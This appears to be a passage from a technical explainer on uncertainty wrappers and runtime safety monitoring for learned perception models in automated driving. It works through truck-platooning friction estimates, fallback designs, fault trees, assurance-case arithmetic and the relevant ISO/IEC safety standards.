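The bounds have the usual guarantee, and the car receives a warning for most of the difficult images, even though no one anticipated the sun's effect. A carmaker that cannot retrain its supplier's network can still do this by training a few small networks of its own and using only their disagreement.

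The developers have to fix the ensemble before calibration, and they should grow the tree on images that were not used to train the ensemble. Networks disagree less about their own training images, so a threshold based on those would be too low for new ones. The developers can also include total entropy as an input to the tree and let the algorithm select among the measures, since the two parts of the total are so strongly correlated.

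The new factor makes the tree harder to read, because an expert on cameras cannot judge whether 0.3 bits of disagreement is a sensible threshold. The leaf where the ensemble members agree also still contains 70 errors, and the expert would have to look at those images to find out what the networks have in common.

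## Deciding how the system reacts to an uncertain output

When an uncertainty wrapper reports a high bound on the error probability, the rest of the system has to react. If a car's camera gives a doubtful speed limit, the car can keep to a lower one. If a model estimates a quantity such as road grip, the software can add a safety margin to the estimate. The reaction has to limit the risk without making the vehicle so cautious that the model brings no benefit.

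*Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues, 2021) proposes one way to handle such uncertainty while the vehicle is driving. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes further designs and compares four of them, using the example of a platoon, in which trucks follow one another closely under automatic control.

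### The safe distance between two trucks

The following truck must be able to stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as the road allows. The safe distance is therefore the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. If both trucks drive at speed *v*, it is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*² / (2*gμ*),

or zero if the result is negative. The first term is the distance that the follower covers during its reaction time *ρ*. The second allows for the possibility that it is still accelerating at a rate *a* during that time. The third is its braking distance at a deceleration *b*. The last term is the leader's braking distance, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the friction coefficient, which measures the grip between the leader's tyres and the road.

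Radar can measure the current distance reliably, but the follower has no direct measurement of the leader's friction. A traditional controller assumes the highest possible value, here 1.1. A learned model could estimate the actual value and let the trucks drive closer together.

Underestimating the leader's friction is the dangerous error, because the leader can then stop in a shorter distance than the follower's software expects. Suppose both trucks drive at 70 km/h, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and the follower can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6.4 m/s². Groß and colleagues do not state the braking value, but their average distances imply roughly this figure. If the leader's friction is 0.8 but the model reports 0.7, the follower keeps a distance of only 4.6 metres, when the safe distance is 8.0 metres.

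### One friction estimate in four designs

The four designs result from two choices. The model's component can supply either a single value with its uncertainty or a whole distribution, and the limit on acceptable uncertainty can be fixed or depend on the situation.

Suppose the model's best estimate is 0.8, and the true friction is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. The true value is above the best estimate about half the time, so the component adds a fixed margin of, say, 0.135 and reports 0.935. The probability that the reported value is too low is 3.4 in a million.

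The *uncertainty supervisor* compares this probability with a fixed limit. If the limit is one in a million, the supervisor rejects the estimate and uses 1.1 instead.

The *adaptive uncertainty supervisor* changes the limit according to the situation. In the platooning study, the limit is 10 in a million while a driver supervises the system and one in a million otherwise. With a driver supervising, 3.4 in a million is acceptable, so the follower uses 0.935.

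The *safety margin selector* receives the whole distribution, which gives an uncertainty for every possible friction value. It selects the lowest value whose uncertainty is within the limit. With a limit of one in a million, it selects 0.943, which is 4.75 standard deviations above the best estimate. The *adaptive safety margin selector* does the same with a limit that changes. When the limit is one in 100,000, it selects 0.928.

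| Design | Limit | Friction used | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 14.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1 in 100,000 | 0.935 | 11.5 m |
| Safety margin selector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.943 | 11.7 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 1 in 100,000 | 0.928 | 11.3 m |

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) treats these designs as variants of "value overriding", in which software replaces a doubtful value with a safe one. In practice, a supervisor accepts or rejects one value, while a selector can choose a slightly more cautious one.

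A wrapper could give a supervisor a bound on the probability of the failure mode "true friction more than 0.135 above the best estimate". For a selector, developers would have to count errors at several margins, such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and calculate a bound for each. Outside the target application scope, the wrapper's bound rises to 100 percent, so all four designs would use 1.1. Groß and colleagues point out that an uncertainty of 100 percent means that the component cannot determine whether the estimate is wrong, not that the estimate is certainly wrong.

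If the software uses several uncertain values, developers can divide the permitted uncertainty among them. With half the limit for the leader's friction, the selector in the example would choose 0.947 instead of 0.943, which adds only nine centimetres to the distance, but a supervisor would reject estimates more often. Fixed shares also waste permitted uncertainty when one value uses less than its share and another narrowly exceeds its own. Developers can instead combine all the uncertainties into one for the safe distance and apply the limit once. However, they would then need to know how the errors depend on one another, a question Groß and colleagues leave open.

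### The platooning simulation

To estimate how much distance each design saves, the researchers simulated two trucks driving at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h, on a German motorway. A driver supervised the system half the time. The friction coefficient was 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow or wet leaves, and 0.14 on ice or standing water, with other values in between. The simulation had these four conditions occur on 300, 100, 60 and 5 days a year, respectively. The figures add up to 465 days, so they make sense only as relative frequencies.

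The true friction followed a bell curve between 0.1 and 1.1. Its standard deviation was 0.02 in perfect conditions and rose to 0.075 on ice. For the two supervisors, the researchers chose the fixed margin that gave the shortest average distance.

| Method | Average friction used | Distance at 0.1 s reaction time | Distance at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case assumption | 1.100 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
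| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 1.060 | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.011 | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.000 | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 0.922 | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.913 | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design shortened the distance by 4.31 metres at both reaction times, because the longer reaction time adds the same 18.68 metres to every distance. The saving is 29 percent at 0.1 seconds, which is realistic only for an automatic controller, and 13 percent at 0.8 seconds, which is closer to a human reaction. Groß and colleagues suggest that road capacity could grow by about as much as the distance shrinks, but the gain would be smaller because the trucks also take up space. If each truck is 16 metres long, capacity at the longer reaction time would grow by about 10 percent.

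The uncertainty supervisor saved about 2 metres compared with the worst-case assumption, and using the whole distribution instead of a single value saved about 2 more. The situation-dependent limit saved only about 0.3 metres. A supervisor has to use the same margin in all weather. At a limit of one in a million, a margin of 0.15 is enough only if the standard deviation is below about 0.032, and in worse conditions the supervisor falls back to a margin of 1.1.

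### What the simulation assumed

The researchers assumed the bell curves for friction in the simulation, rather than getting them from a wrapper or another estimator, and gave them to the four designs, so every stated uncertainty was exactly right. The results therefore show how much distance one could save with perfect knowledge of the uncertainty, but not that a real model and wrapper could justify limits of one in 100,000 or one in a million.

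Assuming a bell curve is particularly optimistic at such low probabilities. Suppose the model mistakes dry asphalt for snow in one of every 10,000 snow reports, and estimates a friction of 0.41 when the true value is 0.8. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06, the probability of such an error is less than one in ten billion. The safety margin selector would choose 0.695, and this value would be too low at least 100 times as often as the limit permits. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) found a similar problem in recordings of drivers on German motorways, where common uncertainty models failed at probabilities of one in 100 million and below.

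The saving also depends on the leader's brakes. The full formula uses the weaker of two limits, road grip and brake force, but the published distances suggest that the brakes never set the limit in the simulation. If the brakes could slow the leader by at most 7 m/s², any friction above 0.71 would give the same braking distance. In the 70 km/h example, the worst-case distance would then be about 5 metres instead of 14.6, and a friction estimate would help only on roads with friction below 0.71.

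### When the designs bring no benefit

A strict limit and an imprecise model can together remove the whole benefit of having a model. In one simulated case, the expected friction was 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.1. A limit of one in a million would require a value of 1.38, which is above the physical maximum, so the follower has to use the worst-case value of 1.1, as it would without a model. Under the same limit, if the expected friction is 0.8, the standard deviation must be below about 0.063 for the selector to improve on the worst case.

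The researchers also found that the choice of limit hardly matters for a very precise model. Under the bell curve, changing the limit from one in a million to one in 100,000 lowers the selected friction by about half a standard deviation, which is 0.01 when the standard deviation is 0.02 and almost 0.04 when it is 0.075. A situation-dependent limit therefore helps most when the model is fairly imprecise but still good enough to improve on the worst case.

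### The cost of frequent fallbacks

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that the uncertainty from a wrapper is often so high that the system would take remedial action too frequently. Schneider and Reich work at Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed the method. The paper suggests combining the uncertainties from several time steps, as the timeseries-aware wrapper does, or increasing safety margins instead of rejecting outputs.

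In the small tree for stop signs, for example, if the car relies on the camera only when the bound is below 1 percent, it can use 1,200 of the 3,000 images and must use its fallback for the other 1,800. The model missed the sign in 50 of those 1,800, so 97 percent of the fallbacks would be unnecessary.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges a runtime monitor by two measures, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability that the monitor causes. A safety target covers only the first. For example, Kläs and colleagues set a limit of 0.2 percent on missed stop signs that the component passes on without a warning. A component that always gave a warning would meet this target but be useless, so developers also need a requirement for how often the system may fall back.

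*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reduces unnecessary reactions by triggering a safety manoeuvre only if a *lower* bound on the risk exceeds a threshold. The car reacts when there is strong evidence of danger, whereas with a wrapper's upper bound it reacts whenever there is too little evidence of safety. In a leaf with few calibration cases and no errors, the upper bound may be too high to accept even though the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is the better choice if continuing could be catastrophic and the fallback is harmless, but many fallbacks can cause harm themselves.

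### When the fallback is unsafe

Schneider and colleagues warn that overly cautious driving does not necessarily improve safety and may reduce it, because human drivers often keep shorter distances than formal safety rules require. They also describe doubts about handing control back to the driver. At automation level 3, the driver is allowed to look away from the road but must take over on request. The driver may need more time to understand the situation again than the car's sensors can look ahead.

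Even increasing the distance takes time. If the adaptive supervisor rejects the estimate in the 70 km/h example, the required distance rises from 11.5 to 14.6 metres. A follower driving 1 m/s slower than the leader needs about three seconds to add the extra 3.1 metres. Braking hard would be quicker but could endanger the vehicle behind. If the wrapper's bound keeps switching between the values of two leaves, the gap will repeatedly grow and shrink unless the software waits for several acceptable estimates before closing it again.

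A default value can also be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. Assuming high friction is cautious when estimating how hard the leader can brake, but low friction is the cautious assumption for the follower's own brakes. *Friction-Aware Speed Planning with Gaussian Process Uncertainty and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, by Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues, addresses the second case. It represents the friction along the road ahead as a distribution and limits the vehicle's speed so that the risk of not stopping in time stays below a chosen level. If both calculations took their friction from the same supervisor, replacing a doubtful value with 1.1 would lengthen the safety margin for the leader's braking and shorten the margin for the follower's.

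Developers therefore have to show that a safe fallback exists before the vehicle needs it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this by requiring a feasible plan that ends in a "safe recovery set", meaning conditions in which the vehicle can remain safe even with incomplete information about its situation. In simulations, the monitor sometimes triggered this plan unnecessarily, and the method does not let the vehicle return to normal operation afterwards.

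No reaction helps if the uncertainty estimate is wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses uncertainty to decide whether a landing aid is available, but warns that the estimates will be inaccurate in abnormal conditions, so a neural network could confidently misguide the aircraft. Schneider and colleagues would therefore assign responsibility for safety to separate, redundant channels that do not depend on the learned model.

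### Limits that depend on the situation

A higher limit can be justified if an error would do less harm. Groß and colleagues give the example of very low speed, at which a rear-end collision is less severe. In their simulation, however, the limit is higher because a driver is supervising. A limit ten times as high adds no risk only if the driver prevents at least nine in ten of the resulting accidents. This is doubtful at a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. In the 70 km/h example with a friction of 0.8, a driver who takes 0.8 seconds to brake would need a gap of about 27 metres, while the adaptive selector allows 11.3 metres.

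Developers could also misuse situation-dependent limits to weaken a safety requirement. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assigns hazards an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), developers rate how often the situation occurs from 0 to 4, and rate both the severity of the harm and the difficulty of controlling the vehicle from 0 to 3. Ratings that add up to 10 give ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, gives no ASIL.

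Suppose "following another truck on a motorway" has the highest rating in all three categories and so requires ASIL D. Developers could divide this situation into many narrower ones, such as "following at 70 km/h on wet asphalt at dusk". If each is rare enough to reduce the frequency rating from 4 to 2, the ratings add up to only 8 and the requirement drops to ASIL B, although the trucks spend just as many hours close together. Clause 6.4.2.7 of the standard's third part forbids this by requiring that the level of detail in the list of situations does not inappropriately lower the ASIL.

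*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) allows developers to add factors to a scenario if the original estimate was too conservative, which may lower the scenario's frequency rating. They can check the resulting division into narrower situations by adding up the risk across all of them and comparing the total with what the original requirement permitted. The leaves of a wrapper's tree can be as narrow as the data allow, because they are used only to estimate the error probability, but a leaf's rarity does not justify accepting a higher error probability in it.

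## Using the bounds in hazard analysis and safety arguments

Even if a car reacts sensibly to every doubtful output, its developers have to show before release that the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually do this in an *assurance case*, a documented argument that supports a claim such as "the car is safe enough at stop signs" with evidence and explicit assumptions. An uncertainty wrapper's bounds can serve as evidence once the developers know which failure mode to bound and how low the bound must be.

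### Finding failure modes with guidewords

Safety engineers take each output of a component and go through a list of guidewords, asking what would happen in each case:

| Output | Guideword | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a stop sign | Omitted | The car crosses the intersection without stopping |
| Report of a stop sign | Unintended | The car brakes for no reason, and the vehicle behind may hit it |
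| Report of a stop sign | Too late | The car comes to a halt inside the intersection |
| Friction of the truck ahead | Too low | The follower keeps too short a distance |
| Friction of the truck ahead | Too high | The distance is longer than necessary |

Every row except the last describes a hazard and needs its own error count. "Too late" also needs a deadline. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 40 metres to stop, including half a second to react. The developers would therefore count an approach as a failure if the component has not reported the sign by the time the car is about 40 metres away, even if it recognises the sign in every later picture.

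### Dividing a target with a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes. Engineers add the probabilities of the causes if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and multiply them if the causes must occur together and are independent. Kläs and colleagues assume that the whole safety function has a target and that engineers can use a fault tree to derive a target for the learned component. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also breaks system-level targets down into component requirements and adds templates for probabilistic arguments.

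Suppose a car also has a digital map of stop signs. It fails to stop if the camera component and the map both lack the sign, or if the brakes or their controls fail. The engineers accept one such event in 100,000 stop signs and allot half of this to the brakes and controls. If the map lacks one sign in 400, the camera component may miss

0.000005 / 0.0025 = 0.002

of the signs. This invented example gives the same target that Kläs and colleagues use.

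Multiplying the two probabilities gives too low a result if the model is more likely to miss the signs that the map lacks. Temporary signs at roadworks are often missing from maps, and they may also look unusual. If the model misses 10 percent of the signs that the map lacks, the probability that both fail is 0.00025, fifty times the permitted value, even though the model's overall miss rate may still be below 0.002.

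A wrapper can use "the map shows a stop sign" as a quality factor. The bound for the leaf without a mapped sign is then the number to enter in the fault tree. But a bound of 0.002 at 99.99 percent confidence requires about 4,600 error-free images in that leaf. A test team that collected them by ordinary driving would have to pass about 1.8 million stop signs.

### Runtime bounds in a fault tree

Engineers normally complete the calculation before the system goes into service and, as Groß and colleagues point out, also fix the probability of every cause then. With a wrapper, the car's software could instead insert the current bound and recalculate the tree while the car is driving. In the small tree for stop signs, the bound is 0.69 percent for a medium-sized sign in daylight and 7.8 percent in darkness. Multiplying each bound by the map's 0.0025 gives about 0.00002 in daylight and 0.0002 in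 darkness, which would be a reason for the software to slow the car at night.

Parts of this already exist. *Component fault trees* are modular, so software can assemble a system's tree from those of its components. The European project DEIS developed ways to analyse such trees at runtime, but its trees had no learned components and used fixed probabilities for the causes. Groß and colleagues also describe SINADRA, a method that estimates the likelihood of an accident in the current situation with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and their conditional probabilities. They suggest that SINADRA could use a component's estimated uncertainty as an input.

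For approval, however, engineers usually need an average over all driving, and the wrapper's separate bounds are not the best way to get one. In the small tree, the average of the separate bounds was higher than the single bound for all 3,000 images together. The wrapper helps the safety argument more by identifying outputs the car should not rely on.

### Why standards set no failure probability for software

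IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, sets a probabilistic target for each safety function. Engineers use the target to judge random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay, but not software faults. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, safety functions consisted only of hardware before programmable systems, and engineers tried to make random failures rarer and less harmful. When software took over these functions, their attention shifted to *systematic* failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake and disappear only if someone corrects that cause.

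Software faults do not occur by chance, so standards prescribe how to avoid, find and tolerate them, but do not require developers to estimate how often the remaining faults will cause a failure.

Kläs and colleagues argue that learned models need an estimate of how often their faults will take effect. Some faults remain in any complex software and contribute to the system's failure rate, whether or not anybody counts them. In a learned model, remaining faults are very likely, and developers cannot remove them one by one. But developers can make this estimate by testing the model on a representative sample.

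This reasoning is sound, but the resulting probability is less stable than a hardware failure rate. If a new road leads thousands of cars past a sign that the model always misses, the failure rate rises at once, although the component has not changed.

### Two criteria for acceptable risk

Kläs and colleagues divide the assurance case into two branches, each with its own criterion for acceptable risk, because an error probability below the target does not show that the developers did everything sensible to make the model safe.

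The quantitative branch has to show that the failure probability is below a fixed target. The target can come from *minimum endogenous mortality*, the principle that a technical system must not add noticeably to the risk of death that people already face. It can also come from a *positive risk balance*, which requires the new system to cause fewer accidents than today's drivers do. The evidence comes from specification, testing and operation. Careful construction improves the model but does not show how often its remaining faults will cause failures.

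The other branch has to show that the risk is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. This matters most when the target is easy to meet. For example, if a function only warns a driver who is about to miss a stop sign, even an unreliable warning may be better than none, so the target could be very lenient. The developer would still have to make any cheap improvement. Conversely, ALARP alone could justify a model that is as good as current technology allows but still far too dangerous.

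Kläs and colleagues also reviewed earlier assurance cases for learned components. Most based their quantitative claims on test results and discussed runtime monitoring only in words. None included a way to estimate how defects in the data affect the measured failure rate. Their own argument combines test results, runtime monitoring and the effect of data defects in one calculation.

### The stop-sign argument step by step

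The target in the example is a probability of at most 0.002 that the component misses a stop sign without giving a warning. The developers must show this with 99.99 percent confidence, using 100,000 test images of stop signs. Let *q* be the upper bound on the model's miss rate inside its target application scope.

If the car never leaves the scope and the component gives no warnings, *q* itself must be at most 0.002. The model must then miss fewer than 149 signs, as in the earlier example with perfect labels.

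The next step allows for use outside the scope, with a probability *s* of 0.0005 and the worst-case assumption that the model always fails there:

*q* · (1 − *s*) + *s* ≤ 0.002.

The permitted miss rate falls to 0.0015 / 0.9995, or about 0.0015. If *s* grew by 0.0001 a month, as in the earlier example of drift, it would reach 0.002 after another 15 months, and even a perfect model could not meet the target.

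Warnings relax the requirement. Kläs and colleagues suppose that the model misses about 200 of the signs and that a runtime check, such as a wrapper, gives a warning for 85 of them. The observed detection rate is 42.5 percent, and its *lower* bound at 99.99 percent confidence is about 30 percent. With *d* for this lower bound, their condition is

*q* · (1 − *s* − *d*) + *s* ≤ 0.002,

which permits a miss rate of 0.0015 / 0.6995, or about 0.0021.

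The last step adds the GPS check, which detects 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope use. This leaves only 0.00025 of the 0.0005 undetected and raises the permitted miss rate to about 0.0025. That rate is higher than the original target because warnings now cover some of the misses. A warning counts only if the car can react to it safely.

The table lists the permitted rates, along with those for test data in which one label in 1,000 is wrong. The approximate numbers of misses in the lower three rows come from the binomial calculation.

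| Included in the argument | Permitted miss rate, perfect labels | Misses in 100,000 | Permitted miss rate, wrong labels | Misses in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Warnings at runtime | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| GPS check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

### Checking the formula

The formula with warnings contains a small error. A miss without a warning inside the scope requires that the car is in scope, the model misses the sign and the check does not notice. The probability of this is at most

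*q* · (1 − *s*) · (1 − *d*) = *q* · (1 − *s* − *d* + *sd*).

Kläs and colleagues leave out the term *sd*, which makes their result too low by about 0.0000003. The permitted rate is still 0.0021, but the error could be serious with other numbers. If *s* were 20 percent and *d* 80 percent, their factor 1 − *s* − *d* would be zero, and the calculation would ignore the model's misses inside the scope. The correct factor is 0.16.

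The numbers in the example are also inconsistent. A model with 200 misses in 100,000 images has an upper bound of about 0.0026 at 99.99 percent confidence, so it would fail even the most lenient requirement in the table. Kläs and colleagues chose 200 only to illustrate the detection rate, but a reader could easily mistake the example for a successful argument.

The argument also combines two statistical bounds, one on the miss rate and one on the detection rate. The union bound guarantees only 99.98 percent confidence that both hold. The developers can restore 99.99 percent by computing each bound at 99.995 percent, which reduces the permitted number of misses from about 161 to 157. They cannot make this adjustment for the expert estimates of out-of-scope use and the GPS check.

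The developers can avoid combining two bounds by directly counting the misses that had no warning. The example has 200 − 85 = 115 such misses in 100,000 images, which gives an upper bound of 0.0016. Adding the remaining out-of-scope use brings the total to about 0.0019, so the model meets the target, which it would miss with the figure of about 0.0021 that the two separate bounds give for the same data. Direct counting works only if the developers fix the warning threshold before they look at the test results. The separate bounds are useful when the evidence on misses and on warnings comes from different datasets.

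### What wrong labels can hide

Kläs and colleagues add the share of wrong labels to the measured miss rate, treating every wrong label as an uncounted miss. They prefer this to an ALARP argument about data quality because, in most projects, making the labels good enough that the remaining errors no longer matter would cost far more than is reasonable.

To measure the share of wrong labels, the developers have to recheck a sample of the images labelled "no stop sign". The dangerous mistakes are stop signs that a labeller overlooked, and the stop-sign test set does not include these images. A wrongly labelled image in the test set shows no stop sign, so if the model correctly reports none, the test counts a miss that never happened. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong among all images and 3 percent of the images show a stop sign. If all the wrong labels concern overlooked stop signs, they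 affect about 3.3 percent of the signs, which is too many to meet a target of 0.2 percent.

The last two rows of the table are also more optimistic than the rest of the argument. By subtracting 0.001 from the permitted rate, Kläs and colleagues implicitly assume that the runtime check detects 30 percent of the hidden misses too. Nobody has measured this, because nobody knows which images are hidden misses. If the check detected none of them, the permitted rate would fall from 0.0011 to about 0.0007. With the GPS check, it would fall from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

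Labelling errors are only one possible defect in the data. Kläs and colleagues have no comparable formula for biased or incomplete data collection.

### Errors per output and failures per hour

A wrapper gives a probability for each output, but many safety targets limit the number of failures per hour. According to Kläs and colleagues, IEC 61508 uses a failure rate for continuous functions, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The probability applies only to functions needed at most once a year. A car that passes ten stop signs a day far exceeds this limit, so its stop-sign function would need an hourly target.

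A probability that looks small for one stop sign can be too high for an hour of driving. If the car drives for one hour a day and passes ten stop signs in that time, the one event in 100,000 stop signs that the engineers accepted in the fault tree amounts to one in 10,000 hours. Even the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

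The conversion is harder for a continuous function. Suppose the following truck in a platoon estimates friction once a second, and each estimate is too low with a probability of one in a million. At 3,600 estimates an hour, an error occurs about every 280 hours on average. But an error causes a collision only if the leader brakes as hard as the road allows. If the leader does this once in 1,000 hours, independently of the errors, the two coincide about once in a billion hours.

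The independence assumption is again the weak point. On a rainy day, the road inside a tunnel is dry, and a model that still assumes a wet road will underestimate friction. If a vehicle has broken down in the tunnel, the leader brakes hard just when the estimate is wrong. The hazard depends on how often the model errs when the leader brakes hard, and ordinary calibration data contain few such moments.

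### Components that fail together

Groß and colleagues identify dependence between uncertainties across time steps and across components as open problems. The timeseries-aware wrapper partly solves the first problem for successive images of one sign, because its developers count the errors of the combined answer.

Suppose two cameras each miss 1 percent of stop signs. If the misses were independent, the probability of both missing the same sign would be 0.01 percent. If a tenth of each camera's misses come from causes that make both cameras miss, such as fog, the probability is at least 0.1 percent. Separate wrappers cannot measure this overlap, because each bound describes only one camera. To measure it, the developers would have to treat the pair as a single component, define the failure mode as "both miss the sign" and count those cases.

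When any single failure is enough to cause the hazard, adding the bounds is always safe, by the same union bound used for the leaves of a tree. Dependence between failures is therefore mainly a problem when engineers claim credit for a backup.

### The gap between achieved and required bounds

The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study was 0.72 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, but because the images were correlated, the justified value may be as high as 3 percent. The stricter limit in the platooning simulation was one in a million, 7,200 times lower than the published bound. This ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because the first figure concerns misclassified signs and the second concerns friction values that are too low. The target in the stop-sign argument was 0.2 percent, so the published bound is less than four times as high.

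More calibration data would not close the larger gap, because the model in the study was wrong in about 0.6 percent of cases in its best leaf. Even an error-free model would need the 9.2 million independent cases calculated earlier to reach 99.99 percent confidence.

Redundancy is the traditional remedy. Two independent components with an error probability of 0.0072 would both fail with a probability of about 0.00005, and three would all fail with a probability of about 0.0000004. But if a tenth of each component's errors have a common cause, the probability that all components fail stays above 0.0007, no matter how many components are added. To reduce that probability to one in a million, common causes must account for no more than one error in 7,200.

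The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 lists ways to make common causes rarer: different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It suggests that developers use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes. But a simulation can only contain causes its programmers thought of. If the developers instead test the redundant system as a whole, they need 9.2 million cases, as many as for a single component.

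Fallbacks have the same limit. To reduce an error probability of 0.0072 to one in a million, a wrapper would have to give a warning for 99.986 percent of the errors. To show this at 99.99 percent confidence, the developers would need about 66,000 errors, all with warnings. At this error rate, they would have to test about 9.2 million outputs to collect that many.

A fallback helps more if its safety does not depend on the learned model. TR 5469 describes a supervisor built without AI that keeps the model's output within safe limits. But if the limits are too simple, the system merely behaves like the supervisor. For example, a truck that always had to keep the distance for a friction of 1.1 would gain nothing from a friction model.

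Today's bounds are most promising for functions with weaker targets. Suppose drivers overlook one stop sign in 500, and a warning function misses 2 percent of signs. If these errors are independent, driver and function together overlook one sign in 25,000. Even a function that missed half the signs would halve the number the driver overlooks, as long as relying on it did not make the driver less attentive. TR 5469 has a separate category, *usage level C*, for AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

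### What current standards provide

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), the original TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. It names uncertainty wrappers as a way to evaluate the quality of a decision, either for automated use or for a person who has to judge the system's proposal. It also warns that classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and that developers who use AI in a monitor have to consider how independent the monitor is of the component it checks.

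The report's advice on statistics broadly supports the wrapper's approach. According to the Indian edition, developers cannot obtain a hard upper limit on a learned component's error rate, but they can determine a confidence interval for the maximum error on a given distribution of inputs. The test data must resemble the data in use. The same passage recommends including rare but dangerous events more often, in proportion to their risk, which can distort the bound. Suppose night images make up 5 percent of real use but half of the test set, and the error rate is 8 percent at night and 0.1 percent by day. The test would give an overall rate of about 4 percent instead of the true 0.5 percent. Developers who follow this advice have to calculate a separate rate for each condition and weight the rates by real use.

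For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough even though nothing is broken. A missed stop sign usually falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on an annex about machine learning in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and adds guidance on safety requirements and evidence.

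ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards, so a component's target has to come from them. It has one clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and another on deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty. An informative annex in ISO's August 2024 draft also lists confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification among its measures. According to the introduction, the variety of applications and the pace of change make detailed requirements impossible, so the document concentrates on principles for a project's own assurance argument. A developer can therefore include a wrapper in this argument, but has to justify the required bound and confidence level independently.

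ISO gave the document the status "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. The revision was apparently meant to have two parts, but the catalogue lists both proposals as abandoned. ISO dropped the proposal for general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March 2026. The 2024 edition is still the published one.

Work on a successor to TR 5469 is further along. The British standards body BSI says the reason for this work is that existing cross-industry standards do not fully cover the requirements for AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for companies to adopt the technology. The new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification. Its first part will contain requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect an AI system. The German standards body DIN says developers are to use it together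 with the existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will provide examples of application. Its committee draft was open for comments until 11 April 2026.
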